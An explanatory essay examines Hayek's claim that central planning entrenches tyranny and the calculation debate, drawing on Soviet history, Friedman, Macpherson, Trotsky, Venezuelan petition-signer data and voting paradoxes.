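# Whether control of a whole economy entrenches tyranny, and whether central planning can work

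## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Some economists and political thinkers have long claimed that a government that directs a country's whole economy gains so much power over its people that its rule becomes tyrannical and hard to end. Economists have also argued since 1920 about whether any government could know enough to run an economy this way. The two questions are connected, because a government that cannot make its plan work may lose power or become more repressive.

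If the state is a country's only employer, landlord and supplier of goods, a typesetter who loses her job for signing a petition against a minister has no other firm to work for. The state also owns her flat and the shop where she buys bread. The government can discourage petitions without banning them or imprisoning anyone, because her neighbours can see what might happen to them if they sign. In a country with many separate owners, losing her job would still hurt, perhaps badly, but she could apply to another printing house, and her landlord would mostly care about the rent.

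The Soviet Union came close to this. *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison, 2002) describes its dictator as very nearly the only owner of capital and the only buyer of labour. Early Soviet constitutions included St Paul's rule that whoever does not work shall not eat, which is more threatening in a country where a single employer can refuse to hire.

### What the terms mean

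Under central planning, one authority decides what a country produces, how, and for whom, in place of separate owners who trade at market prices. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek defined it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". Shopkeepers and steel firms also plan, and Hayek saw the dispute as whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each plan for themselves.

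Most of what governments do in an economy is therefore not central planning. Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) gave the claim its best-known form. In it, he accepted limits on working hours, bans on poisonous substances, extensive social services, and public provision of things like roads, where charging each user is difficult. He opposed controls on prices and quantities. A factory owner can still decide what to make under a law that caps the working day, but not under an order that fixes the output of shoes.

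Public ownership of some industries is also different from control of a whole economy. A state railway can buy its steel at the market price, and its drivers can leave for other employers. The distinction was less clear in Hayek's day, because some socialists saw the first as a step towards something close to the second. *The Socialists' Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom* (Benzecry, Jensen and Smith, 2025) documents that several British socialists, including Hugh Dalton and Evan Durbin, wanted to nationalise a few industries as a first stage towards public ownership of most industries.

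Scholars still argue over whether Hayek meant his warning to apply to the welfare state too. Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail think he did, in which case Western Europe's experience has refuted him. Caldwell (2010), in *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State*, replied that the 1944 book was about state ownership of the means of production. He said Hayek took up the welfare state only later, arguing that interventions gradually pile up until a country has central planning that nobody chose. Caldwell is right about the main target, but the 1944 book already contains a version of this later argument. Hayek wrote there that a planner who impedes the market beyond a certain degree will have to extend the controls until they cover everything. The case against full planning does not depend on that claim, which needs evidence of its own.

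Concentrated economic control is one authority's power over most of a country's jobs, capital and supplies, whether that authority is a government or a private company. It is a wider idea than central planning, because a government could own every factory and still have its managers follow prices rather than a detailed plan for every firm. Economists call this market socialism. Many of the socialists Hayek was answering feared concentrated private control. Benzecry and colleagues found that these socialists expected capitalism to end in giant combines whose economic power would become political power, and that they wanted key industries in public hands for the sake of democracy. Some of them also worried, as Hayek did, about what a planner might do with so much power.

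Tyranny is rule by people who can coerce others at will and whom the ruled cannot lawfully restrain or replace. This definition does not depend on how harsh the rule is, so it includes a mild despot whom nobody can dismiss and excludes a strict government that loses court cases and elections.

This definition leaves out something Hayek cared about a great deal. Makovi argues in *The Freedom of the Prices* (2016) that Hayek objected most deeply to economic direction itself, because it lets somebody else decide which purposes each person may pursue, and that he valued elections only as a means of protecting individual freedom. That is a coherent moral position, but if directing the economy already counts as tyranny, the claim is true by definition and no country's history can count as evidence for or against it. The claim can be tested only if tyranny means something that planning might or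 might not cause.

Power is entrenched when holding it makes it easier to keep. Rulers can entrench themselves through formal rules, such as by redrawing electoral districts, but *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015) shows that ordinary policy can have the same effect. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, a source of money and volunteers for Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. A government that assigned every job would be able to weaken opponents and favor supporters in this way throughout the economy. Entrenchment need not be sinister, though. Constitutions entrench rights, and Franklin Roosevelt set up Social Security, the American public pension, so that no later politician could scrap it.

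### The argument in three links

With these terms in place, the claim breaks down into three links.

1. Control of livelihoods gives control of people. An authority that controls jobs, homes and supplies can reward or punish anyone by granting or withholding them.
2. A plan puts decisions in the hands of a few. An electorate cannot settle millions of questions about what to produce, so a small group of officials settles them, with little check from anyone else.
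3. Those few become hard to remove. They can use the economy to keep supporters loyal and to deprive opponents of the means to organise.

Whoever controls people's livelihoods can coerce them. When decisions shift to a few officials, the public can no longer lawfully control that power, and the result is tyranny. The tyranny is entrenched because the officials are hard to remove.

Each link could fail while the others held. Courts might guarantee all citizens a job and a ration whatever their opinions, so that officials controlled supplies but could not use them as a weapon. A parliament might keep real authority over the plan. Durbin, replying to Hayek in 1945, had in mind public boards that answered, through a supreme economic authority, to a freely elected parliament. And officials who controlled every shop in the country might still fall to a palace coup or a general strike.

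The full conclusion needs all three links to hold, so it is less secure than any one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that control of livelihoods led to control of people in four out of five planned economies, that power then passed to an unchecked few in four-fifths of those, and that the few became entrenched in four-fifths of these in turn. All three links would then hold in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of cases, or about half, even though each is fairly dependable.

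### What "inevitably" could mean

People who state the claim often say that planning "inevitably" leads to tyranny, and Hayek is partly to blame for the resulting confusion. In his introduction, he said the developments he feared were not inevitable, since people could prevent them if they saw the danger in time. But on the same page he called fascism and Nazism "a necessary outcome" of the socialist trends that came before them. Critics focused on the stronger wording. In a 1964 passage that Caldwell quotes, the American economist Paul Samuelson remarked of the promised loss of liberty, "One still waits," and pointed to the political freedoms of Scandinavia under active governments.

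If "inevitably" means always, the claim is that every country that adopts full central planning becomes a tyranny and stays one. One clear case of a country that planned its whole economy for many years, kept its civil liberties, and voted its planners out would refute it. The Scandinavian countries are not counterexamples, because no country in Western Europe ever adopted comprehensive planning.

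A more cautious version of the claim is that planning usually ends in tyranny unless something prevents it. This version best fits Hayek's denial that he thought tyranny inevitable, since he hoped his own warning might help prevent it. One fully planned country that stayed free would not refute this version, because defenders could point to whatever had saved that country. They could keep finding a new safeguard after each counterexample, so to make the claim testable they have to name the safeguards in advance, such as independent courts or newspapers with their own supply of paper. Several planned economies that lacked those safeguards and stayed free would then be strong evidence against the claim.

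The weakest reading is that tyranny is more likely with central planning than without it. This could be true even if most countries with planned economies stayed free. A rise in the risk from 5 to 20 per cent would be enough, and would be serious. To refute this reading, one would have to show that countries with planning became tyrannies no more often than otherwise similar countries without it.

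Nobody has been able to run that comparison cleanly. Caldwell notes that a fair test would need a country that voted to nationalise the means of production, and no such country exists. The Soviet Union, the Eastern bloc, North Korea and Cuba all planned their economies and suppressed political liberty, and Caldwell counts them in Hayek's favour. They support Hayek less than they seem to, because in most of them rulers who had already taken power without free elections introduced the planning. Planning and tyranny would therefore have appeared together even if planning had no political effect. These countries may be better evidence about whether planning entrenches tyranny, since a dictator who took power without it may still need it to stay in power.

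### What prices do, and whether a plan could work without them

The political argument rests on the assumption that somebody can direct a whole economy. Many economists have doubted this, starting from the role of prices in a market.

Suppose a tin mine closes. There is less tin available, the buyers who need it most outbid the rest, and the price rises. A cannery now has a reason to use thinner plate or switch to another metal, and miners on another continent have a reason to dig more. Makers of the substitute metal get more orders and look for more ore. Hardly any of these people know that a mine has closed, and they don't need to, because the higher price is enough to move them in the right direction. Hayek used tin as his example in 1945, and he was impressed by how little each person had to learn for thousands of them to adjust.

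Prices also make it possible to compare different ways of doing the same thing. Suppose a railway can go through a hill or round it. The tunnel route needs 5,000 tonnes of steel and a million hours of labour, and the longer route needs 9,000 tonnes and 600,000 hours. Engineers can build either, but they can't tell from engineering alone whether 4,000 tonnes of steel are worth more than 400,000 hours of labour. With steel at £500 a tonne and labour at £20 an hour, the tunnel route costs £22.5 million and the longer route £16.5 million. If steel rose above £2,000 a tonne, the tunnel route would be cheaper. Both prices reflect what else people could do with the steel and the labour, so the cheaper route is roughly the one that takes less away from everyone else.

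Prices are only a rough guide because they leave out some costs and needs. A factory that pollutes a river pays nothing for the damage unless the law makes it. A rich buyer can outbid a poor one whose need is greater. Hayek also did not think that markets adjust perfectly.

Prices matter to the political argument as well. Hayek stressed in 1944 that nobody's will determines the price in a competitive market. If a cannery cannot afford tin, other users have outbid it, and no official has looked into the owner's opinions. An authority that sets the terms on which people get things can take their opinions into account. A government that abolishes markets therefore gains this power over people, as well as losing the information that prices provide.

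The feasibility objection is that a central planner would have no meaningful prices. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises posed the calculation problem, which is that without markets for capital goods (the machines, buildings and materials used to make other things) there are no prices for comparing ways of producing. Hayek's knowledge problem is that the facts needed for good economic decisions are scattered among people and cannot all be given to one mind. Some of those facts are tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words or data. If Mises and Hayek are right, a government can own and direct everything and still have no sensible way to choose between the tunnel and the long way round.

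A tyranny can survive bad planning for decades if it can afford enough coercion. Empty shops lose a government supporters and may eventually bring it down, but officials who miss their targets can also use threats to get the work that wages no longer draw out. Harrison modelled the Soviet case as a game between a dictator, who chooses how much to spend on monitoring, rewards and punishments, and producers, who choose how hard to work. In the model, heavy coercion could keep output high and the system stable, provided that the dictator could afford it and producers believed the threats. The history is at least consistent with this. Soviet output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987, and after the economy began to collapse in 1990, real incomes fell by a third in four years. Harrison attributes the collapse to the rising cost of coercion and the dictator's loss of reputation, with the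 strikes of 1989 as the trigger, and rejects the view that the system was bound to fail from the start.

Mises opened the debate in 1920 with an article against Otto Neurath's proposals for a "natural economy" without money. The Polish economist Oskar Lange began his reply in 1936. He proposed that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when stocks piled up. Hayek published the political argument in 1944 and his essay on knowledge in 1945. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) recounts how professional opinion has moved back and forth since then: many economists thought that Lange had won, the socialist Robert Heilbroner conceded in 1990 that Mises had been right, and doubts about that verdict grew again after the financial crisis of 2008.

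AI has reopened the question of whether central planning can work, because it might supply what the planner lacks. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) summarises an article in which the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu argues that AI makes a socialist economy possible. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on the economics blog Streetwise Professor, is a scornful reply. AI has also reopened the political question. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), it sharply reduces the labour that mass surveillance requires, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it could make non-democratic regimes more stable.

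## How control of jobs and supplies gives control over people

Hayek makes the fullest case that control of livelihoods gives control of people in the seventh chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*. He argued that control of the economy can't be confined to economic matters. He was answering planners who admitted that a directed economy would need something like a dictator, but who promised that the dictatorship would be limited to economic matters. One of them, the American writer Stuart Chase, thought political democracy could survive if it confined itself to everything else.

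### Hayek's argument

Hayek says that nobody except misers has purely economic ends. People want money for a daughter's piano lessons, a trip home or a move to a quieter street, so somebody who controls only the economic side of life still controls what they need for all of these.

Money matters because it lets people choose which wants to give up. Suppose a woman earning £400 a week takes a pay cut of £20. She can give up whatever she will miss least, perhaps the cinema, and keep her subscription to an opposition newspaper. People can call such a loss "merely economic" because they decide what to give up. Suppose instead her employer pays her partly in kind, with a flat, canteen meals and a place at a holiday camp, and takes away the holiday. The loss may also be worth £20 a week, but her employer has chosen it. Hayek called money "one of the greatest instruments of freedom ever invented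 by man", and he distrusted proposals to reward people with housing, travel or privileges instead.

The crux, Hayek says, is that almost everything people do depends on goods and services that others provide, so an authority directing all production controls the means to almost every end. It must therefore decide which ends to serve and "what men should believe and strive for". He had written nearly the same sentence in a 1939 pamphlet. DBx (2022), in *bonus quotation of the day*, a post on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes it and takes it to mean that the more the state controls resources, the more it controls which ends people can pursue. This claim about degree is easier to defend than Hayek's own wording.

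Control of the means gives a planner the power to favour some people's purposes over others' but does not force him to use it, and Hayek's wording conflates the two. A planner who allots paper has to decide how much goes to newspapers and how much to wrapping, but he need not decide which newspapers get it, since he could sell it to all comers at a posted price. Hayek thought it certain that planners would use the power, because people want planning precisely in order to promote some ends over others. He may well be right, but this prediction about how officials behave needs evidence.

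Even without ration books, when people draw cash wages and spend them freely, the authority controls what they can buy because it decides what the shops stock, at what price and in which districts. Hayek's best example is state control of foreign currency, a seemingly technical banking matter that can stop people from travelling abroad or buying foreign books and journals. He thought this gave governments more control over opinion than any absolute monarch of the seventeenth or eighteenth century had.

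Hayek cared even more about the choice of work. To get the right number of people into each trade, a planner must control entry, pay or both. Hayek imagines a weak boy who badly wants a job that his weakness makes difficult. In a competitive market, he can often get a start by accepting less money and prove himself later. If an authority fixes pay for the whole trade and picks candidates by a standard test, how much he wants the job counts for very little. He has lost some freedom, though nobody has punished him for anything. This becomes political control when the officials who decide on his application also consider his opinions, because they can then punish him without charging him with an offence or proving anything in court.

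### Where the famous lines come from

Hayek took the motto of his seventh chapter from Belloc (1912), *The Servile State*, where the original reads "to control the production of wealth is to control human life itself". Hilaire Belloc was writing about capitalism, which he described as a society in which a few people own the land and capital and can grant everyone else a livelihood or withhold it. He expected it to end in compulsory labour for the owners' benefit, and he thought that attempts at socialism would lead to the same result. His remedy was to spread property among most citizens. The line therefore applies to a small class of private owners as much as to a state.

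The other line, which heads Hayek's ninth chapter, comes from the exiled Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky. In late 1935 and early 1936 the Soviet Communist Party expelled hundreds of thousands of members, tens of thousands of them as "Trotskyists". The police arrested the most active, and Stalin used the newspaper *Pravda* to advise local bodies not to give the others work. Trotsky (1936) wrote that where the state is the sole employer, "this means death by slow starvation". He said the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat had become "who does not obey shall not eat".

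Hayek's version replaces "this" with "opposition", which turns Trotsky's remark about one instruction into a general law that Trotsky did not draw. Trotsky thought the Soviet Union would fall back by decades without its planned economy, and he wanted the workers to overthrow the officials while keeping state ownership. He was Stalin's bitter enemy and not a neutral witness, but he had no wish to discredit public ownership, so his testimony on this point carries some weight. He also makes clear that the authorities did not rely on refusing work alone. They treated help for exiled oppositionists as a crime, even when it came from relatives. A sole employer can starve people only if nobody else can feed them, and in this case the secret police stopped others from doing so.

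### Friedman's dissenter and Macpherson's worker

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the American economist Milton Friedman asks the reader to imagine somebody campaigning for capitalism in a socialist country whose government sincerely wants to allow this. The campaigner must first earn a living, and the government controls every job. Friedman grants that a government might refrain from dismissing its critics, but he thinks the American government's treatment of its own employees after the Second World War shows how hard this is.

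A campaign also needs money. In the socialist country the people with large incomes would be high officials, who are unlikely to pay for it. Small donations from many people would do, but the campaigner would need money to persuade them first. Radicals in capitalist countries have relied on rich patrons, such as Friedrich Engels, or on publishers who will print whatever sells. Even with money, the campaigner would still have to get paper from a state factory, printing from a state press and a hall from a state landlord. In a market, Friedman says, paper merchants supply the communist *Daily Worker* as willingly as the *Wall Street Journal*.

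Friedman thought the state could not simply pay for dissent, because funding everyone who asked would soon use up the money, and funding only some would require officials to choose among the dissenters. He dismissed the idea too quickly. Many democracies give public money to opposition parties under a formula tied to votes or seats, so the funding does not depend on an official's approval. But such a formula does little for a movement that has no votes yet, which is the case that worried him.

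Friedman's main real example is the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947 the American film industry shut out about 150 writers as suspected communists or sympathisers. One of them, Dalton Trumbo, wrote *The Brave One* under the name Robert Rich. The script won an Oscar, which nobody claimed, and in January 1959 the producer admitted who had written it. Friedman quotes a *Time* report that blacklisted writers were by then responsible for at least 15 per cent of Hollywood's films. He condemned the blacklist as collusion that destroyed freedom, and argued that it failed because studios could make money by cheating on it. He found it hard to believe that a state-owned film industry would have hired these writers.

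He is probably right about the state-owned industry, but it is generous to say that the blacklist failed. It officially lasted about eleven years. The writers who did find work had to hide their names, so the market protected some of their income but very little of their public voice. In *Market Morals*, the political theorist Corey Robin (2013) quotes a sharper verdict, which recalls the old American belief that a society of many competing interests will keep its members free. Hollywood had plenty of competing interests, but they did not seem to protect anyone once the congressional investigators arrived.

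The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson challenged Friedman's more basic claim that markets coordinate people without coercion. Friedman had based this claim on a model of independent households that could live off their own resources, and so traded only when trade made them better off. In a 1968 article, part of which appears in the blog post *milton friedman elegant tombstones* (2012), Macpherson replied that most workers under capitalism do not have enough capital to support themselves, so they have no choice about whether to sell their labour. He concluded that Friedman's proof fails, because Friedman would agree that people are coerced when they have no choice.

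Macpherson did find a gap in Friedman's argument. Friedman required only that people be free to refuse any particular exchange. A worker who can turn down any one employer, but not all of them, meets that requirement and still has to work for somebody. Hayek had already taken the opposite view in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). In a passage quoted in the essay *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, he says that a man is not coerced when the threat of starvation drives him to take a distasteful, badly paid job, unless someone created his plight in order to direct him. He made an exception for a monopolist who can withhold something indispensable, and a state that owns every workplace is surely such a monopolist.

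The political argument does not need a settled definition of "coercion". The typesetter who signed the petition has to work for somebody in either kind of economy, but the two differ in whether one annoyed minister can keep her out of all work. Friedman's argument holds on that point. Macpherson's objection is stronger when employers share an interest. For example, a hundred factory owners who disagree about religion and foreign policy may all turn away a known union organiser.

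### Ten employers and one order

Suppose a dissident applies to ten employers, and each has a probability of 0.5 of refusing her because of her opinions. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.5 to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. If all ten follow a single order that is as likely as not to exclude her, the chance is 0.5. She is then about five hundred times as likely to end up with no work, even though each employer is no more likely to refuse her than before.

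Having many employers protects a job seeker only if they decide independently. Ten state ministries that share one personnel file are in effect a single employer, and so are private firms that share a blacklist, for as long as the blacklist holds. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that ten employers agree on a blacklist, and that otherwise each decides separately, with an even chance of refusing her. The chance that all ten refuse her is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 0.101. Another thousand employers would barely reduce it, because nearly all of the danger comes from the agreement.

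Having more employers helps a blacklisted worker if some of them are willing to break the blacklist. If each of ten firms independently has a one in ten chance of secretly hiring her, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. With thirty firms it falls to about 0.04. This is roughly Friedman's account of the Hollywood blacklist. The manager of a state factory might also hire her secretly, but he would not keep the profit from a good worker, and he would be defying the authority that employs him.

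Hayek also argued that a member of a small racial or religious minority is freer with no property, provided that other members own businesses and can hire him, than as a nominal co-owner of everything in the country. A few friendly employers are enough to protect his freedom if nobody can give them orders.

### What happened to people who signed

The best evidence of a state using jobs to punish ordinary opponents comes from Venezuela. Over eighteen months from late 2002, more than 4.7 million people signed one or more of three petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not". Chávez won the vote in August 2004, and a computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters, then spread through the public sector. Officials could type in a person's identity number and see at once whether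 that person had signed the third petition.

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) matched the lists of signers to Venezuela's national household survey. After the list circulated, the signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The working paper (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) matched about 146,000 people by birth date, sex and small local district, and compared signers with non-signers from 1997 to 2006. The pay gap between the groups was steady until 2004 and shifted against the signers in 2005.

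The signers were better educated than average and more likely to live in the capital, so something other than punishment might have lowered their pay. But educated people who had not signed saw no such fall. Signers of the third petition, whose names were in the software, lost about 9 per cent of their earnings, while people who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss. An ordinary economic shock would be unlikely to affect only the signers of one petition.

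The evidence on how the punishment worked is less clear. Signers became 1.7 percentage points less likely to hold public jobs, a drop of about a tenth. They also moved into informal work, which usually pays worse and is less secure. That move had begun in 2003 and 2004, before the software spread, although a pro-government legislator had already put signers' names online. In a 2008 survey of 1,248 people, 24 per cent of those who had changed jobs because of a layoff blamed their political opinions. Only 13 per cent of the whole sample had changed jobs for any reason, so the 24 per cent figure comes from a small group.

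Before the petitions, the public sector employed only about 17 per cent of the workers in the data, but the effect of full control can't be estimated by multiplying the 5 per cent loss by six. The loss could be much worse, because Venezuelans who lost public jobs could sell things on the street or work for a cousin, and under complete state ownership they could not lawfully do either. It could also be smaller, because about a third of the adults in the matched data had signed, and no government can starve a third of its workforce and still meet its plan. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that even the milder Venezuelan punishment reduced national output by over 3 per cent by pushing people into jobs that suited them less well, though this is a rough figure that assumes workers and employers share the gains from a good match equally. Trotsky's oppositionists were a small fraction of the Soviet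 party, and a sole employer's threat is probably most useful against small groups like theirs, whose treatment everyone else can see.

The Venezuelan data show that dissenters suffered losses, but not whether the threat of such losses kept anyone quiet. Bryn Rosenfeld's *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) comes closer to testing that in the post-communist world. Rosenfeld used surveys to compare middle-class people who work for the state with those who work in the private sector, and found weaker support for democracy among the state employees. This fits the idea that depending on the state makes people cautious, but people who already trust a regime may also be more likely to apply for its jobs, so a gap in attitudes is weaker evidence than the timing of the Venezuelan losses.

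To study pressure at work more directly, Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi surveyed Russian employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election for *Political Machines at Work* (2014). Many employers had pushed their staff to vote. This was most common in firms that the state owned or could put under financial pressure, and workers who depended heavily on their employer were more likely to be targeted. A private firm that depends on state contracts may therefore offer little independence from the state. None of these countries had a sole employer, so the studies show only a weaker form of the mechanism, and its full effect has to be inferred from theory.

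### Could law, unions or a guaranteed income break the link?

A country could plan its economy and still forbid managers to sack people for their opinions. Hayek accepted a similar protection for judges, because he thought their independence important enough to justify a guaranteed position. He denied that everyone could have the same guarantee, because a planner who could neither cut people's pay nor dismiss them would have to move them between jobs by direct order. That is a good argument against guaranteeing everyone their present position, but it does not rule out a narrower law that lets managers close a workshop while forbidding them to single out petitioners for dismissal.

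A breach of the narrower law is hard to prove because a planning authority can give a respectable reason for almost anything it does to anybody. Hayek mentions Central European governments that had legal protections for national minorities but could still ruin a minority by restricting the industries in which its members worked, without breaking the letter of those protections. A court could recognize this if it were willing to question the government's economic reasons, and whether courts can do so under a plan depends on what happens to general rules. A law protecting jobs also leaves officials in control of promotions, housing and supplies.

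Unions could do more, because a union that can stop production has its own power. Soviet workers had unions, but Trotsky reports that the party made the final decisions in them and that officials were appointed from above. Their record is therefore little evidence of what independent unions could do. A union with its own funds and elected leaders could defend a sacked typesetter even against a sole employer. It would protect people by making the planner's control of the economy less complete, since he would have to bargain with an organisation he did not control.

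An unconditional income would address both Trotsky's and Macpherson's concerns, because someone who receives enough to live on, whatever she says or does, does not have to fear starvation or take a job. Hayek himself saw no threat to freedom in guaranteeing everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing in a country as rich as Britain. In a planned economy, though, a dissenter's income would come from the authority she criticises, so it would protect her only if officials could not stop the payments. Even then, she would have to ask the state for the other things on Friedman's list, including paper, a press and a hall.

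## How a single plan shifts decisions to a few people

Hayek argued in chapters 5, 6 and 10 of *The Road to Serfdom* that a freely elected parliament could not decide how officials use their power in a state that owns every workplace and printing press. A single plan, he said, needs a ranking of everything people want. Voters may agree that there should be a plan but disagree about the ranking, so parliament hands the choice to boards of experts. In his account, the boards cannot follow general rules and have to decide case by case. Eventually their posts, and the posts above them, go to people who will do whatever the plan requires.

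### A ranking of everything people want

A planner with a fixed amount of steel has to choose between hospital beds, tractors and bicycles, and so has to decide how many bicycles a hospital bed is worth. In a market, nobody has to decide this for the whole country. Hayek concluded that a plan for everything presupposes "a complete ethical code" in which every human need has its place. His examples included whether to provide more milk for children or better wages for farm workers. Ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against stealing, don't determine how much milk a country should produce.

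Nobody could write such a code, he thought, because each person, selfish or selfless, knows and cares about only a tiny fraction of other people's needs. People also agree less as the state takes on more. Nearly everyone wants the police to catch murderers, and most people want public schools, but almost everyone has a different opinion about how many shoes should be made.

The share of national income that a government spends is a poor measure of its control over the economy, though Hayek used it to estimate roughly when that control becomes dangerous. German public authorities directly controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income in 1928, and he thought they therefore controlled almost all of economic life indirectly. French governments have spent more than half of national income for decades, yet voters still remove them from office. Much of that money goes on pensions, which pensioners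 spend as they like.

A planner also doesn't need the whole ranking in advance. He can start from last year's plan and ask whether a little more steel should go to tractors. Hayek accepted this in his eleventh chapter, where he wrote that planners discover conflicts between needs as they go along and create the code by deciding particular cases. But he argued that if officials settle the values while they settle the details, parliament can't decide the values and leave only the details to them.

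Planners could avoid part of the problem by letting shoppers do some of the ranking. The market socialists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner wanted people to stay free to choose what they bought and where they worked. Otherwise, they argued in a passage quoted by Benzecry and colleagues, administrators would control "the most personal and intimate aspects of human life". Parliament would then have to rank only what shoppers can't, such as investment, defence and public services, which is still a long list but much shorter than Hayek's.

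### Three groups and three plans

Hayek compared voters who want a plan but disagree about its aims to people who commit to a journey together before agreeing where to go. For example, a parliament with three groups of equal size might have to choose one big programme of investment, in housing, steel or farming.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | Housing | Steel | Farming |
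| Steelworkers | Steel | Farming | Housing |
| Farmers | Farming | Housing | Steel |

Townspeople and farmers both prefer housing to steel, so housing beats steel by two to one. Townspeople and steelworkers both prefer steel to farming, so steel beats farming by the same margin. But steelworkers and farmers both prefer farming to housing, so farming beats housing. Whichever plan parliament adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

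Hayek had a slightly different deadlock in mind. Suppose each group likes its own plan best but would rather have no plan than either of the others. "No plan" then beats every plan by two to one, even though every member of parliament wants a plan.

Circles are rare when there are few options. If each of three voters picked one of the six possible rankings of three plans at random, a circle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 18. With a very large number of such voters, the chance that no plan beats all the others is about 9 per cent for three plans and nearly a half for ten. This fits Hayek's remark that there need be no majority for any one course when the possible courses are "legion". Real voters don't choose at random. If they could place all the plans on one scale, say from least to most investment, and each liked a plan less the further it lay from their favourite,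 the middle voter's favourite would beat every other plan. But plans for a whole economy differ in too many ways for anyone to count on voters placing them on one scale.

So majority voting may fail to settle on any plan, but that doesn't mean a dictator must step in. Parliaments face the same problem whenever they divide up money, and they still pass budgets every year. Suppose three groups share £90 million equally. Two of them can vote to take £45 million each. The group left out can then offer one of those two £50 million and keep £40 million, and so on without end. Parliaments get past this because they restrict who may propose what, parties strike bargains, and the losers accept the result knowing there will be another vote.

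Townspeople and steelworkers could likewise agree to build some houses and some steelworks. Hayek answered that the parts of a plan have to fit together, so a parliament that amended it clause by clause would make it incoherent. It might approve tractors but reject the steel needed to make them. He is right about amendments, but parliament could still choose between complete drafts whose parts already fit.

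That would give a great deal of power to whoever writes the drafts and decides the order of voting. In the example, a chair who wants housing can put steel against farming first. Steel wins, and then housing beats steel. A chair who wants farming can start with housing against steel, and one who wants steel can start with farming against housing. Each result would win a majority in the final vote. The voting problem therefore gives much stronger support to the modest claim that decisions drift towards a few people than to the claim that democracy must collapse.

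### From parliament to boards

A parliament that can't produce the plan its voters asked for starts to look like a "talking shop", and people say that experts should take planning out of politics. Hayek could point to socialists who wanted roughly this. In 1932 Harold Laski, a political scientist and prominent Labour thinker, proposed that the House of Commons should confine itself to airing grievances and debating general principles, while its bills gave government departments wide powers to fill in the rest. Members could still challenge a department's orders through a vote of no confidence. Laski also asked, without answering, whether a Labour government moving towards socialism could risk letting the next election overturn its measures. Benzecry and colleagues quote a stronger view from the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, who held in 1937 that dictatorships were more likely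 than democracies to introduce planning in large modern societies.

Hayek didn't object to parliaments delegating in itself. A parliament can leave a war to a general because the general has one aim. An economic planner has thousands of competing aims, and only the people who have all the facts know what must be given up for what. Parliament can accept or reject their plan, but it will rarely find a majority for a different one, and the planners can defend any unpopular part as essential to the rest. Hayek expected parliamentary debate to survive as a safety valve that might even stop some flagrant abuses. He also thought that giving different industries to different boards would not be enough, because separate plans don't add up to a single plan. He expected people to end up calling for one person with authority over all the boards.

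His evidence for this last stage was Germany, where he said democracy had broken down before Hitler took office. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning did govern largely by emergency decree from 1930. But Germany had no central plan at the time. The country was in a severe depression, and large parties in parliament wanted to destroy the republic. The German case shows that deadlock can make people want a strong leader, but planning did not cause the deadlock there.

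In Chapter 6, Hayek explains how the boards would work by contrasting the Highway Code, which tells drivers how to behave on any road, with an official who orders each driver where to go. A government can publish the first kind of rule years ahead, without knowing whom it will help. No such rule can settle how many pigs farmers should rear, which coal mines should stay open or what boots should cost. Those decisions depend on the circumstances of the moment, and somebody has to judge whose interests matter more, which citizens can't foresee.

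The contrast is too sharp, and Hayek admitted that the line is very difficult to draw in practice. A housing office can allot flats by a published points system, and rationing can give everyone the same amount of butter. Governments in market economies also make many individual decisions, such as where to build a motorway, and courts can check them for bias. A full plan requires far more of these decisions. No points system can settle which of two mines a ministry should shut, and to overrule the ministry, a judge would have to understand the plan well enough to say what should replace the lost coal. This step in the argument seems sound for much of what planners do, but not all of it.

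### Why the worst might get on top

Hayek argued that thugs had come to run Germany because the system itself favours them. Many people in 1944 believed this had happened by accident, and that decent people could have run the same system for the general good. Once people lose patience with parliament, Hayek said, they look for somebody who can get things done. Such a leader needs a large body of followers who think alike and obey, and they are more useful to him than a loose majority at an election. Hayek gave three reasons why this body would not contain the best people.

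He thought that education makes people's views and tastes more varied, so a large group with uniform views must come from people with lower moral and intellectual standards. This is his weakest point. He offered no evidence for it, and education did little to protect Germany from Nazism. Nazi students had taken over the national students' union by 1931. He also confused taste with morals, since people with different tastes in novels can still agree that torture is wrong.

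Next, he said, the leader recruits docile people who have no firm convictions and will accept a ready-made creed if they hear it loudly and often enough. This is partly true, but every mass party, including democratic ones, recruits such people. Repetition works best when nobody can answer back, which requires control of the press. So gullible followers probably help a dictator more in keeping power than in gaining it.

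Hayek's best reason is that people unite more easily against an enemy than behind a positive programme. He pointed to the Jews in Germany and the kulaks, the better-off peasants, in the Soviet Union. Demagogues in market economies use enemies too, but planners have an extra motive because they are responsible for every shortage. When bread runs out, people know to blame the government, so it helps the government to be able to blame saboteurs instead.

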